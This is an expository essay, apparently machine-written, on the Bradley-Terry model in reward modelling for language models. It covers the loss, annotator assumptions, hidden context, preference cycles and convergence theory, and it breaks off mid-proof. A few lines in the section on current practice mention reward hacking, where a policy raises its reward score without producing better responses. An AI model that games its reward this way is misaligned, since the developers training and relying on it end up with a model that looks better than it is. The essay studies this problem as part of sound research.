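# The Bradley-Terry model in reward modelling, and whether a correct ranking is enough for optimisation

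## Reward models, pairwise comparisons and the Bradley-Terry formula

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to measure how good the response is. Developers of language models use these numbers to improve their models at tasks where no program can check the answer, such as summarising a text or giving advice. To build a reward model, they usually show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and collect thousands of these choices. The standard rule for turning the choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry (BT) model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for rating items compared two at a time, such as teams in a league or wines in a tasting.

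Under the BT model, the gap between two scores determines how often people would choose one response over the other. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argued in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that optimisation only requires a reward model to rank responses correctly, and that an ordinary classifier can learn to do this. Whether they are right depends on how developers use the scores after training.

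### Why people compare responses instead of scoring them

When people mark responses out of ten, one person may give a seven where another gives a five, and the same person's scoring may drift over an afternoon. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs using human judgements of video clips one or two seconds long. They found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores.

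Christiano and colleagues tested comparisons against exact scores by replacing the human with an oracle that knew the task's true reward. In one condition the oracle reported only which of two clips had earned more reward; in the other it gave the exact total for each clip. Although a comparison carries less information than a score, learning from comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the totals varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict. On the Atari games the two methods often gave different results, but neither was consistently better.

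Comparisons are still noisy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), researchers who judged the same pairs of summaries agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

### One comparison, from label to improved model

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries. One of their source texts is a Reddit post by a young man who wants tips for his first ever date, at the beach. Suppose a labeller sees two summaries of the post. Summary A mentions that this is a first date and that the pair will cycle there, while summary B omits both facts. The labeller picks A, and the choice is added to the dataset.

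The reward model starts as a language model that can already write summaries. The researchers add a new output layer that returns a single number instead of predicting the next word. The model reads the post with each summary separately and gives each one a score. If a person preferred summary A to summary B, training adjusts the model's weights so that A's score rises relative to B's. After enough pairs, the reward model can score summaries that no person has seen. Reinforcement learning relies on this because it needs far more judgements than people can supply. Christiano and colleagues, for example, solved their tasks with human feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions.

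In the last step the researchers optimise a policy, which is the language model being trained, treated as a distribution over responses to each prompt. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring summaries more likely. People preferred summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones in the dataset 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a model ten times larger, which had only learned to imitate human summaries, 43% of the time.

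In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to general requests and called the result InstructGPT. To collect comparisons faster, they had labellers rank four to nine responses at once, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. Labellers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of GPT-3, which has over a hundred times as many parameters.

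### The formula and the loss

Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses. The BT model states that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. There is an older way to write the same thing. Give each response a positive strength u = e^r; then A wins with probability u(A) / (u(A) + u(B)).

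Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Their strengths are 7.39 and 2.72, so the chance that a person prefers A is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. That chance is 50% if the scores are equal, 88% if A scores 2 points higher, and 95% if A scores 3 points higher.

To fit the scores, developers minimise the negative log-likelihood of the choices they collected. For one pair this is

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

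averaged over the dataset. With the scores above, a labeller who picks A adds a loss of 0.31 and a labeller who picks B adds 1.31. Each label also moves the gap, and the size of the push equals the probability that the model had given to the opposite choice. A vote for A widens the gap with a push of 0.27, while a vote for B narrows it with a push of 0.73. If 73 out of 100 people vote for A, the pushes almost exactly cancel and the gap stays at 1. So the loss asks for more than the right order. It asks for gaps that match how often people choose each side. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

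The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to every score changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the loss. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73% as scores of 2 and 1. Labellers normally compare two responses to the same prompt, so the constant could even differ between prompts without affecting the probabilities or the loss. Developers therefore choose the zero point themselves. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged 0, and Stiennon and colleagues did the same with the reference summaries.

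The lack of a fixed zero is visible in practice. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes how a team at Amazon trained a language model, reports the scores that one BT-trained reward model gave to responses in several public datasets of human preferences. The responses people had rejected in Arena Human Preference averaged 12.08, while those people had preferred in HH-RLHF averaged −4.23. These averages don't show that the first group is better, and Chang and colleagues warn against using them to rank the datasets.

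Multiplying the scores changes the predicted probabilities. Doubling every score turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2, which raises the predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scored response from 73% to 88%. If people prefer that response 73% of the time, the loss increases.

### Where the formula came from

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of paired comparison in 1927. In his model, each item's impression on the judge varies between occasions with Gaussian noise, and the judge picks the item that makes the stronger impression. Around the same time, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo wrote down the formula with strengths while working on chess tournaments. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about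 choice, which implies that the odds of picking A over B stay the same whatever other options are available. Thurstone's model differs from the BT model only in the curve that turns gaps between scores into probabilities, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two usually fit data about equally well. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) also cites evidence that the exact choice of curve matters little in applications.

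Christiano and colleagues brought the formula to deep reinforcement learning. They justified it briefly, as an established way to estimate scores from pairwise preferences and a special case of a choice rule due to Luce and Roger Shepard. They compared it to the Elo system, in which the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win. The plain formula implies that human error vanishes as the gap between scores grows, but people make mistakes even on easy pairs, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random. Stiennon and colleagues used the plain formula and credited earlier work on learning to rank search results. Ouyang and colleagues took their loss from Stiennon and colleagues.

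The case for the formula in these papers rests mostly on precedent, and then on the fact that it worked. Sun and colleagues complain that this line of work never spelled out what one must assume about human labellers for a model of matches between players to apply to them. (It amounts to an assumption about how their errors are distributed.)

### How far developers still use it

Developers now use two other sources of reward alongside reward models trained with the BT loss. When a program can check the result, they use that check as the reward. In *SWE-Critix* (2026), for example, a model predicts whether an attempt at a coding task will pass its tests, and receives +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. When no such check exists, many developers now use a generative judge, a language model that writes an assessment before giving a verdict. The judge in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026)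 reads a conversation and two candidate responses, reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of each, scores each for helpfulness, and then ranks them.

According to *Open Rubric System* (2026), scalar reward models in the BT style are still the standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Recent reports suggest that this is out of date for the most advanced large models. For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek replaced scalar reward models with a generative judge that uses written grading criteria (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) says NVIDIA prefers judges because they generalise better than BT models to new material, which lowers the risk of reward hacking, where the policy raises its score without getting better. NVIDIA was still using a judge in October 2026. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes comparing every response with a fixed response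 from another company's model and averaging the scores over a list of criteria. *GLM-5* (2026) combines rule-based checks, trained reward models and generative judges, on the grounds that judges are harder to exploit but give more variable scores.

The Amazon team, by contrast, used an open BT-trained reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, for the final stage of training. It used checkable rewards earlier and left this stage until last so that the reward that is easiest to game had the least time to do damage. The stage raised the model's win rate from 83% to 89% on a benchmark of hard prompts and from 39% to 53% on creative writing, with another language model as the grader. Even so, Chang and colleagues call the reward model's scores unbounded and noisy, and point out that a higher score does not always mean a better response.

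Some developers have also kept the BT loss after replacing the scalar model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) trains a generative judge, which compares responses with a fixed reference, on preference pairs with a loss much like the one above. All these reports come from developers who publish their training recipes, so they are weak evidence about companies that do not.

### What developers do with the scores

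The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the policy and returns the one with the highest reward. This does not change the policy's weights. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) tests reward models this way with N = 64.

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, usually with a policy gradient method. The algorithm samples responses, scores them, and shifts the weights to make a response more likely if its reward is above some baseline and less likely if it is below. The shift is larger when the reward is further from the baseline. In GRPO, the variant that the Amazon team used, the baseline comes from the other responses sampled for the same prompt.

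Developers usually add a KL penalty, a cost on how far the policy moves from its starting point, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. The quantity to maximise is then

average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

where β sets the price of moving. For a single response, the penalty is β times the logarithm of how much more likely the response has become. A response that is now ten times as likely as at the start loses 2.3β from its reward. Stiennon and colleagues wanted the penalty for two reasons: it stops the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's output close to the text on which the reward model was trained.

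Scores also affect trade-offs. A training run averages rewards over many prompts, so a gain on one prompt can offset a loss on another. A developer with separate scores for helpfulness and safety may add them.

Each of these uses might tolerate some distortion of the scores and break under others. Two kinds of distortion matter here. An affine transformation multiplies every score by a positive constant and adds a constant, which leaves the ratios between gaps as they were. A monotone transformation applies any strictly increasing function, which keeps the order and may change every gap. Here are three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 4, where the true reward is the unobserved score that the labels are assumed to reflect:

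| | A | B | C | Gap A to B | Gap B to C | Ratio of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward r | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 : 2 |
| Affine: 2r + 3 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 2 | 4 | 1 : 2 |
| Monotone: r³ | 1 | 8 | 64 | 7 | 56 | 1 : 8 |

All three rows rank C above B above A. If Sun and colleagues are right, a developer could train on any of them and lose nothing that matters. In earlier work, Christiano and colleagues clipped the true rewards for Atari games to little more than their sign, and this was good enough. They ruled out clipping for the simulated robots because the relative size of the rewards mattered to learning. The claim therefore needs checking separately for best-of-N, policy gradients, KL penalties and trade-offs between prompts. Each may need only the order of the scores, or also the ratios of the gaps between them, the absolute size of those gaps, or a common zero.

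## What the formula assumes about the people who compare

The claim that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly assumes that a correct ranking exists. The Bradley-Terry formula makes the same assumption, because it gives every response a single score.

### From biased annotators to the formula

Sun and colleagues set out what one has to believe about annotators for the formula to hold:

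1. Every response y to a prompt has a fixed true score r(y).
2. Each annotator adds a personal bias b(y) to that score and picks the response with the higher total. The choice itself involves no chance; all the randomness comes from which annotator happens to get the pair.
3. Across annotators, the difference between the biases on two responses follows a standard logistic distribution, meaning that it falls below any number t with probability σ(t).

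The derivation is short. An annotator picks A when r(A) + b(A) > r(B) + b(B), that is, when

b(B) − b(A) < r(A) − r(B)

Under the logistic assumption, an annotator prefers A to B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), which is the Bradley-Terry formula. The same formula follows if annotators agree on the scores and the comparison itself is random.

The logistic assumption also fixes the unit of the scores. A standard logistic distribution has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so one point of reward is a little over half a standard deviation of the disagreement between annotators. If they disagreed twice as widely about every pair, the fitted gaps would halve, even though the responses were no closer in quality. The formula also assumes the same spread for every prompt, so where people disagree more, the same difference in quality produces a smaller gap in BT scores.

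With three responses, the logistic assumption requires all three differences in bias to have the same logistic distribution, which is possible only because the differences are not independent. The difference between A and C is the sum of the difference between A and B and the difference between B and C. If those two were independent, their sum would have twice the variance of each and would not be logistic. They are dependent because b(B) enters one with a minus sign and the other with a plus sign. Sun and colleagues point out that all three differences have the required distribution if each bias is an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail, and all the biases have the same scale.

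To see why, write u(y) = e^r(y) for the strength of a response, as before. With Gumbel biases, the total that a random annotator gives to y falls below x with probability exp(−u(y) · e^−x). For A to win, A's total must land at some x and B's total must fall below it. Adding up over all x, and substituting t = e^−x, gives

P(A preferred to B) = ∫ u(A) · e^−(u(A) + u(B))t dt = u(A) / (u(A) + u(B))

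with t running from zero to infinity. This is the BT formula in its older form, and it holds for every pair at once.

Gaussian biases give Thurstone's model instead, because the difference between two Gaussian variables is also Gaussian. Hamilton and colleagues describe a psychological account from the 1960s that can lead to either model. Suppose an impression consists of many small stimuli. If people respond to the average of the stimuli, the impression is approximately Gaussian and Thurstone's model follows. If they respond to the strongest one, the impression has a Gumbel distribution for most familiar kinds of stimuli, and BT follows.

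Neither model obviously describes how someone compares two summaries, but the choice between them matters only for very lopsided pairs. If both models predict that people prefer A 73% of the time at a gap of 1, then at a gap of 3 BT predicts 95% and Thurstone's model 97%. At a gap of 5, BT predicts that people prefer B in one of 150 comparisons, and Thurstone's model in about one of 1,000.

### Annotators who want different things

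Disagreement among annotators distorts the fitted rewards more than the shape of the noise does. Suppose 60% of annotators value A one point above B, 40% value B five points above A, and everyone votes for the response they value more. On average, annotators value B more, by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 points. But A gets 60% of the votes, so BT fits a reward for A that is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, higher than B's. If the true reward is the average of the annotators' values, BT ranks the two responses in the wrong order. The logistic assumption fails here because the annotators' biases fall into two separate groups.

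Noisier annotators would help, because people who care little would vote less consistently and the vote would then reflect how strongly people feel. If each annotator also made BT-style errors around their own values, the 60% would pick A only 73% of the time, while the 40% would pick B more than 99% of the time. A's share of the vote would drop to 44%, and BT would put B ahead by 0.24, which is the right order but much too small a gap.

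*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity. In the paper's hypothetical example, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for students from low-income families. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the few who need the money.

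Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested this on HH-RLHF, where labellers judged some pairs of chatbot replies by which was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. In the original data the prompt usually indicated the criterion, because most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to elicit harmful behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They tested the trained models on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful reply higher in 4% of pairs, and one trained only on helpfulness labels did so in 52%. For the model trained on both, the figure was 25%.

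A variant that predicts a spread of scores for each reply and judges it by the low end brought the figure down to 13%. It was about as accurate as the ordinary model on harmless prompts (66% against 68%). Hidden context therefore does cause damage, but the experimenters had to hide the context themselves to show this.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that BT can rank responses correctly when hidden context adds noise to their values. The noise must be independent between responses and have the same distribution for all of them. Then, except in unusual cases, BT fitted to many evenly paired comparisons ranks responses by their average value, whether the noise is Gaussian, uniform or any other shape. The logistic curve is therefore necessary for correct gaps but not for a correct order. The result does not apply to the 60/40 example, because the two groups' biases are not independent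 noise of this kind.

Where BT does get the order wrong, another training method may not do any better. Suppose half of people value B three points above A and the other half value it one point below. B is then better on average by one point. If instead half value B one point above A and half value it three points below, A is better on average by one point. The votes split evenly in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this example to prove that no method can always recover the average ranking from comparisons alone. A classifier trained on the same votes has the same problem. A developer would also need to know how much people care, for instance from what they would pay for the answer they prefer. It is also debatable whether the average is the right target, since it gives the most weight to people with the most extreme preferences.

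### Fitted scores rank responses by win rate

When the assumptions fail, a BT fit still settles somewhere, and for evenly paired data the resulting order is easy to work out. Suppose that labellers compare every pair in a set of responses equally often, and write p(A, C) for the share who prefer A to C. At the minimum of the loss, the pushes on each score cancel. For response A this means

Σ σ(r(A) − r(C)) = Σ p(A, C)

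where both sums run over every other response C. The left side is the number of wins that the fitted scores predict for A if it meets each of the others once. The right side is the number it actually gets.

Suppose the fitted score of A is higher than that of B. A then has a higher predicted chance than B of beating any third response, and a predicted chance above one half of beating B. A's predicted total is therefore higher than B's, and so is its actual total, because predicted and actual totals are equal. By the same reasoning, responses with equal scores have equal totals. The fitted scores therefore rank responses by average win rate, even if the BT model is false. Voting theorists call this average the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the result for voters with hidden context, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) treats it as established.

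Ranking by win rate can contradict both the average and the majority. In another of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples, everyone values C at 2. Response A is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the rest. Response B is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the other 10%, none of whom like A. On average A is worth 6, B 2.8 and C 2, and a majority prefers A to each of the others. But B beats C so reliably that its win rate is 65%, against 60% for A. Fitting BT to these shares gives scores of about 1.03 for A, 1.17 for B and 0 for C:

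| Pair | Share who prefer the first | Share that BT predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 46% |
| A against C | 60% | 74% |
| B against C | 90% | 76% |

BT predicts the wrong winner for the first pair, and it does so with unlimited data.

Whether this counts as an error depends on what the scores are for. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, treat BT scores as one of several summaries of the same preference probabilities, alongside average win rates and a method like Google's PageRank, and note that no ranking method is best on every criterion. BT can also be defended without any claim about psychology. Hamilton and colleagues show that among the sets of probabilities that reproduce each item's number of wins, the BT probabilities have the highest entropy, which roughly means that they add the fewest assumptions to the win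 totals. A developer who is happy to rank responses by win rate has no reason to object to BT's order.

However, the win rate depends on the opponents. If labellers in the example never compared B with C, BT could match the other two shares exactly, and it would put A 0.41 above both. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that, for language models, the fitted reward depends on which policy wrote the responses people compared, even with unlimited data. Adding near-copies of C to the original example would widen B's lead over A, because B would collect more easy wins. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* cites work from 2025 that reweights the BT loss to make it robust to such copies.

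### Linear reward functions and unanimous votes

So far, the fit could give each response any score. A real reward model computes scores from features, which restricts the rankings it can produce. In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. For example, a developer might freeze a language model and train one linear layer on its embedding (the vector of numbers that represents a prompt and response).

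*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests such linear reward functions against two standards from voting theory. First, if every voter prefers one response to another, the reward should rank the preferred response higher. Second, if the majority preferences on all pairs form a ranking that some linear function can produce, the reward should produce that ranking. The paper proves that fitting with the BT loss can violate both standards, even when every voter ranks every response.

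The counterexample uses two features. Responses A, B and C have feature values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and each has a twin with slightly less of the first feature. C's twin also has a tiny bit more of the second. A majority ranks A and its twin first, then B and its twin, then C's twin, and C last. The minority ranks the C pair first, then the B pair, then the A pair, but it also puts C's twin above C.

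The twins are so close to the originals that comparing a response with its own twin hardly affects the loss. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on comparisons between the A, B and C pairs. Voters split in the same proportion on all of these, so the best BT scores for A, B and C are evenly spaced. A positive weight on the first feature and almost none on the second produces this spacing. With these weights, C's twin scores below C because it has less of the first feature, even though every voter prefers the twin. A larger weight on the second feature would have reproduced the majority's whole ranking but fitted the vote shares less well.

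The theorem also covers the hinge and exponential losses, so a developer can't avoid the problem by switching from the BT loss to another common convex loss on score differences. More flexible reward functions help. If the fit can give each response any score and all pairs are compared equally often, BT never ranks B above A when everyone prefers A to B. This is because anyone who prefers B to some third response also prefers A to it, so A's win rate is higher. BT can still rank B above A when only a majority prefers A, as the table above shows. The counterexample applies most directly to small models on frozen embeddings, since most large reward models adjust their features during training.

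Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical, and they did not try to outperform existing methods. They propose a rule that ranks responses by how many others each one beats in a majority vote, as far as a linear function allows, and never reverses a preference that everyone shares. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports an algorithm that violates the two standards less often than linear BT on both synthetic and real preference data, but how to run it efficiently on many responses is still an open problem.

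### Majorities that go in a circle

If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three numbers can reproduce their choices. Psychologists have long disputed whether individuals have such cyclic preferences, but groups can have them even if no individual does. Munos and colleagues describe a population of three equally common types. One type prefers A to B, another B to C, another C to A, and each is indifferent about the remaining pairs. Two thirds of the votes on each pair then favour A over B, B over C and C over A.

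All three responses win half their comparisons, so BT gives them equal scores and predicts an even split for every pair. A reward model has no correct ranking to learn here. The fitted ranking is also sensitive to small changes in preferences. If slightly fewer people prefer A to B, B gets the top score and a policy that only maximises reward will always produce B; if slightly more do, it will always produce A. Munos and colleagues propose training a model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then looking for a policy that no other policy beats on average. In the example, that policy gives each response about a third of the time.

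Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward function can represent the majority's preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. They also prove that with three or more labellers, whose rankings are drawn at random from a fairly general model, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. This second result is less serious than it sounds, because the cycle may be among mediocre responses that no optimiser would choose.

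Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, built a model that can represent cycles without examining every pair separately. It gives each response a vector instead of a number. In the simplest version the vectors have two entries, and the log-odds that people prefer A to B are

s(A, B) = v₁(A) · v₂(B) − v₂(A) · v₁(B)

If the second entry of every response's vector is 1, the log-odds that A beats B reduce to v₁(A) − v₁(B), as in the Bradley-Terry model. But three vectors of length 1, set 120 degrees apart, form a cycle in which each response beats the next 70% of the time. With enough entries, the vectors can reproduce any pattern of pairwise log-odds.

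On a test set that Zhang and colleagues built to contain cycles, their vector model was almost always right, while BT did about as well as guessing. This result only confirms the algebra, which shows that a single score cannot represent a cycle. The vector model also consistently beat BT on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and an early abstract of *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reported a lead of up to 9.1%. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) continues this work by separating the part of people's preferences that a single score can express from the cyclic part.

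Some evidence suggests that BT loses little to cycles in practice. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) examined 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two language models. If each model had a single score, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, would add up to zero. Xing found that 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds broke this rule, whereas sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average. Noise would produce a result that large less than 1% of the time, so no set of single scores explains the votes exactly.

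The best BT fit nevertheless lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison, where a fair coin flip carries one bit, and part of that loss was sampling noise. The evidence for cycles also weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). BT is therefore not exactly true for ranking whole models, but it is a very close approximation. Because the votes pool many prompts and voters, the test cannot show how common cycles are among responses to one prompt.

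### Differences that annotators miss

When a vote splits almost evenly, BT infers that the two responses are almost equally good. Xing points out that the difference may instead be large and hard to see. One answer may be fluent but subtly misleading, and a hurried labeller may judge both by their style. Xing writes the log-odds of a vote for A over B as

log-odds = η + β · (r(A) − r(B))

where r is the judgement that people would reach after careful thought. The multiplier β measures how much of the difference gets through to the vote, and η stands for habits unrelated to quality, such as favouring whichever answer comes first. With full attention (β = 1) and no such habit, a gap of 3 gives A 95% of the votes. With β = 0.1 it gives A 57%, and BT records a gap of 0.3.

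If β is the same for every pair, the ranking stays correct because all the gaps shrink by the same factor. The ranking can be wrong when some differences are easier to see than others. In Xing's example, the true rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The difference between B and C is obvious and the other two are subtle, so A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 88% of the time. The majority prefers the better option in every pair, but BT ranks B above A.

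These are almost the same vote shares as in the table above, where they came from attentive people with different tastes, so we can't tell from the votes which explanation is true. Xing proves more generally that many combinations of reward, attention and habit fit any given set of vote shares equally well. Neither more labels of the same kind nor a larger reward model can therefore identify the right combination. If labellers systematically favour a familiar format, BT can still fit the votes perfectly, so the fit gives no sign of the habit, and the format will be counted as part of the reward.

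When annotators pay little attention, their labels are also less informative. The number of votes needed to establish which of two responses is better grows with 1/β², so halving β roughly quadruples it.

Xing's direct evidence on attention comes from a much simpler task. In an existing dataset, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The multiplier varied sixfold between participants. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how large the difference was. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, since people decided faster when it was large. These figures may not hold for people comparing long answers. But annotation platforms usually record decision times, and Xing suggests that they release this data. It could help distinguish a near-tie from a difference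 that labellers failed to notice.

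## Fitting scores when each response is compared only once

Chatbot Arena and reward models both use the Bradley-Terry formula, but with very different amounts of data per item. Chatbot Arena ranks language models. Sun and colleagues cite a ranking of 130 models from more than 1.7 million votes, so the average model took part in over 26,000 comparisons. A reward model scores responses, and a typical dataset contains each response in only one pair, so there are N/2 comparisons for N responses.

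### Why separate scores need many more comparisons

Suppose a developer gave every response its own score and fitted the scores directly, as the arena does for models. Two responses share a scale only if a chain of comparisons links them. If the developer picks pairs at random, some responses will probably remain uncompared until the number of comparisons reaches about (N/2) · ln N, where N is the number of items being scored. For 130 models that is about 316 comparisons, and the arena had over 5,000 times as many. For 100,000 responses it is about 576,000, but a dataset that uses each response once has only 50,000 comparisons.

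Sun and colleagues put the theoretical minimum on the order of N log N comparisons, and reported that the best available guarantee required on the order of N log³ N. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites sharper proofs that close this gap. They show that, with random pairs, on the order of N log N comparisons are enough for the largest error in any score to shrink to zero as N grows.

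Lester Ford proved in 1957 that finite best scores exist, and are unique up to a constant, if and only if every split of the items into two groups leaves each group with an item that has beaten one in the other. Comparisons can link all the items and still fail this condition, for example when one item wins all its comparisons. Raising that item's score always makes the data more likely, so its best score is infinite.

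If each response appears in only one pair and has its own score parameter, widening the gap between the winner's and loser's scores always lowers the loss, to 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. The best fit therefore makes every gap infinite. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the BT loss to the policy itself and needs no separate reward model. Fitting a separate score to each response would only reproduce the labels, and a new response would have no score.

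### One scoring function for all responses

Sports analysts have a similar problem when they want to rate a team before it has played. Their solution is to predict its strength from features, such as who is in the team or how much money it has. In 1973 Springall built this into the BT model by making each score a weighted sum of features. The log-odds that A beats B are then

w · (x(A) − x(B))

where x(A) and x(B) are the feature vectors and w is the vector of weights. This is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two sets of features. Later work replaced the weighted sum with smooth curves, and reward modelling replaces it with a neural network.

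Features help because every comparison now carries information about the same weights. Suppose labellers compare 1,000 pairs of summaries, where no summary appears twice and one summary in each pair mentions exactly one more key fact than the other. If the number of facts is the only feature and labellers pick the fuller summary in 731 pairs, the best weight is ln(731 / 269), or 1.0 per fact. This estimate is as good as if labellers had judged one pair 1,000 times.

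In the neural version, one network scores each response's embedding, and the loss depends on the difference between the two scores. A developer could instead feed both embeddings into one larger network and train it to predict the winner. Sun and colleagues point out that this would not produce a score for a single response, and that swapping the two responses might not reverse the prediction. The function would also be harder to learn because it would have twice as many inputs.

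Fang and colleagues classify reward modelling as a BT model that uses features and gives items no scores of their own, so a response's reward depends only on its features. Two responses with the same embedding get the same reward, however many people prefer one to the other.

### Noise in the labels determines the size of the gaps

In the example with key facts, the weight depended on how often labellers disagreed with the majority. If they had picked the fuller summary in 950 pairs, the weight would have been 2.9, and with 999 pairs, 6.9. If they had picked it every time, the weight would have grown without limit.

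The same happens with any number of features. Suppose labellers never make a mistake and some setting of the network's weights ranks every training pair correctly. Every doubling of the scores then reduces the loss. Perfect labels show which response is better, but not how much better. Three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 4 would produce the same labels as three with rewards of 1, 8 and 64. The gaps between the trained model's scores would depend on the network and on when the developer stopped training.

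Better annotators make the gaps between BT scores harder to recover, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use those gaps. It matters less if Sun and colleagues are right that a correct ranking is enough for optimisation.

Real labels are noisy, but a large network may be able to fit all of them, including the mistakes, because each pair has only one label. It then behaves as if each response had its own separate score, and the score gaps on the training pairs grow without limit. The gaps reflect disagreement among labels only if the network has to treat similar pairs alike.

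Developers can keep the scores finite by penalising large values, and Fang and colleagues note that this also makes the solution unique. However, the penalty affects the gaps between scores. For a single pair with one label and a penalty of λ times the square of the gap, the best gap is about 2.8 when λ = 0.01 and about 1.2 when λ = 0.1, even though the label is the same. With many similar pairs, the labels outweigh the penalty, but for unusual responses the size of the gap may depend mostly on the penalty the developer chose.

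### The convergence theorem

Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained with the BT loss can recover the true preference probabilities even when each response appears only once. Write n for the number of comparisons and d for the number of entries in an embedding. The theorem has five conditions:

1. The embedding is known and fixed, its entries lie between 0 and 1, and the true reward is a function of it. People choose according to the BT formula.
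2. The true reward is β-smooth, which roughly means that it has β bounded derivatives. (This β has nothing to do with the price of the KL penalty.)
3. Very lopsided pairs are rare. For a random pair, the probability that a given side's true chance of winning is below t is at most C · t^α, where C is a constant and α is between 0 and 1. If α = 0 this rules nothing out. If α = 1 and C = 2, then in at most 2% of pairs does the first response have less than a 1% chance of winning.
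4. The network uses ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, and all its weights lie between −1 and 1. Its depth L grows at least as fast as log n. Its width and its number of non-zero weights grow with n at rates that the theorem specifies, and most of its possible weights are zero.
5. Training comes close to the best possible fit. On average, the final training loss exceeds the lowest loss that any such network could reach by no more than a constant times the error bound below.

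The theorem measures error by the truncated KL risk. For one pair, let p be the true probability of an outcome and p̂ the network's prediction. The risk is the average over pairs of

Σ p · min(B, log(p / p̂))

where the sum runs over the two outcomes, A wins and B wins. Without the cap B, a single confident mistake could make the average infinite. The result is that, for large enough n,

risk ≤ constant · B · φ · L · log² n

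where φ equals a factor between 2 and 16 times

n^(−(1+α)β / ((1+α)β + d))

If the depth grows like log n, the bound shrinks to zero at this rate, up to logarithmic factors. The bound depends on the number of comparisons n, but not on how many times each response is compared. So the theorem settles the worry about sparse comparisons. A dataset of 50,000 pairs of different responses can work if the responses share a smooth scoring function.

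### How the proof works

The proof adapts work by Bos and Schmidt-Hieber on neural network classifiers. It splits the error into three parts: how far the best available network is from the true probabilities, how far training stopped short of the best fit, and how much the particular labels in the sample can distort a network's fit.

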